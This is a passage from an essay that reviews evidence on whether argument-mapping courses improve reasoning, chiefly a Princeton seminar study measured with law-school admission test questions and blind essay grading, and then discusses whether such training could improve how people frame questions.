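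Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) ran that study at Princeton and reported it in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Between 2013 and 2017 they taught 105 first-year students in seminars of fifteen. Students mapped passages from professional philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and David Lewis. The course was designed to give them at least ten hours' practice a week, as much as the software recorded for the Melbourne students in a whole semester. Students got help with drafts, revised them, and then received written comments on the finished maps, often with a model solution. The teachers withheld grades during the semester because they thought grades would distract from the comments.

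The 56 students in the control group took ordinary Princeton courses. Many of them had wanted to join the seminar, but it had no room. At the start and end of the semester, everyone answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. These questions are very different from mapping exercises.

Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, and control students 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as 0.71 standard deviations, based on the spread of the students' improvements. Using the spread of their starting scores instead, which is closer to the Melbourne method, gives about 0.5. Seminar students also started slightly lower, and students with lower starting scores tended to gain more. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar students' advantage to 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

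This is still a substantial gain for one course, and more convincing than the Melbourne result. In other recent studies where students took both tests, gains on the law school questions were a third as large as those on the test van Gelder and colleagues used. However, Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random, and their control students got no intensive teaching. The gain may therefore owe less to the maps than to having three instructors for fifteen students.

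In a separate comparison, a grader marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 from a large lecture course without knowing who had written them. The seminar essays had a clearer structure, presented the arguments more accurately and showed better understanding, and they scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall. With so few seminar essays, the true difference could be from about 0.3 to 1.5, and nobody had compared the two groups' writing beforehand.

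Princeton University's *PHI 550* (2019), a seminar for first-year graduate students in philosophy, also uses argument maps, so some future professionals now practise with them. No one has published a measurement of how this practice affects the students.

### Analysing an argument and choosing a question

Someone could map the argument about Al Qaeda perfectly without asking why it matters whether the United States declared war. If the writer wanted to know whether the army could hold prisoners without trial, a question about the laws of detention might have been more useful. The marker has no basis for giving credit for noticing this, because the exercise starts from an argument somebody has already chosen. The essay grader at Princeton also scored how well students handled assigned arguments, and the rated critiques of conceptual arguments in AI safety have the same limit.

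There is good evidence that practice improves the analysis of arguments. The data don't show whether it improves the judgement of questions, because a verdict on a trolley case is not a judgement about whether a question is well framed. The disease scenario is a closer test, since a person who is good at framing should notice that the two wordings describe the same choice. Instructions to consider other descriptions didn't help philosophers notice this, but the enforced wait was only fifteen seconds and they got no feedback afterwards.

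The philosophers and the mapping students also trained differently. The students spent a semester on graded exercises, whereas the philosophers, as Andow says, had never practised giving verdicts on cases. Verdicts may be as trainable as argument analysis if someone finds a way to give feedback on them. One simple method, which needs no correct answer, would have trainees judge a case, judge a reworded version some weeks later, and then see both answers side by side.

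Mapping might even improve framing a little. Students have to write down assumptions that a text leaves unstated, and a rule against using different words for the same thing makes it easier to notice when a word has two meanings. That is how the Al Qaeda exercise exposes the ambiguity in "declare war". Players of Demski's version of the builder/breaker game look for confused words in the same way.

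A mapping course could test part of this by giving its students the disease scenario at the end. If the course halved the 47-point gap between the two wordings, researchers would need about 480 people, half of them randomly assigned to the course, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Cullen and colleagues taught 105 students in five years, so several universities would have to take part.
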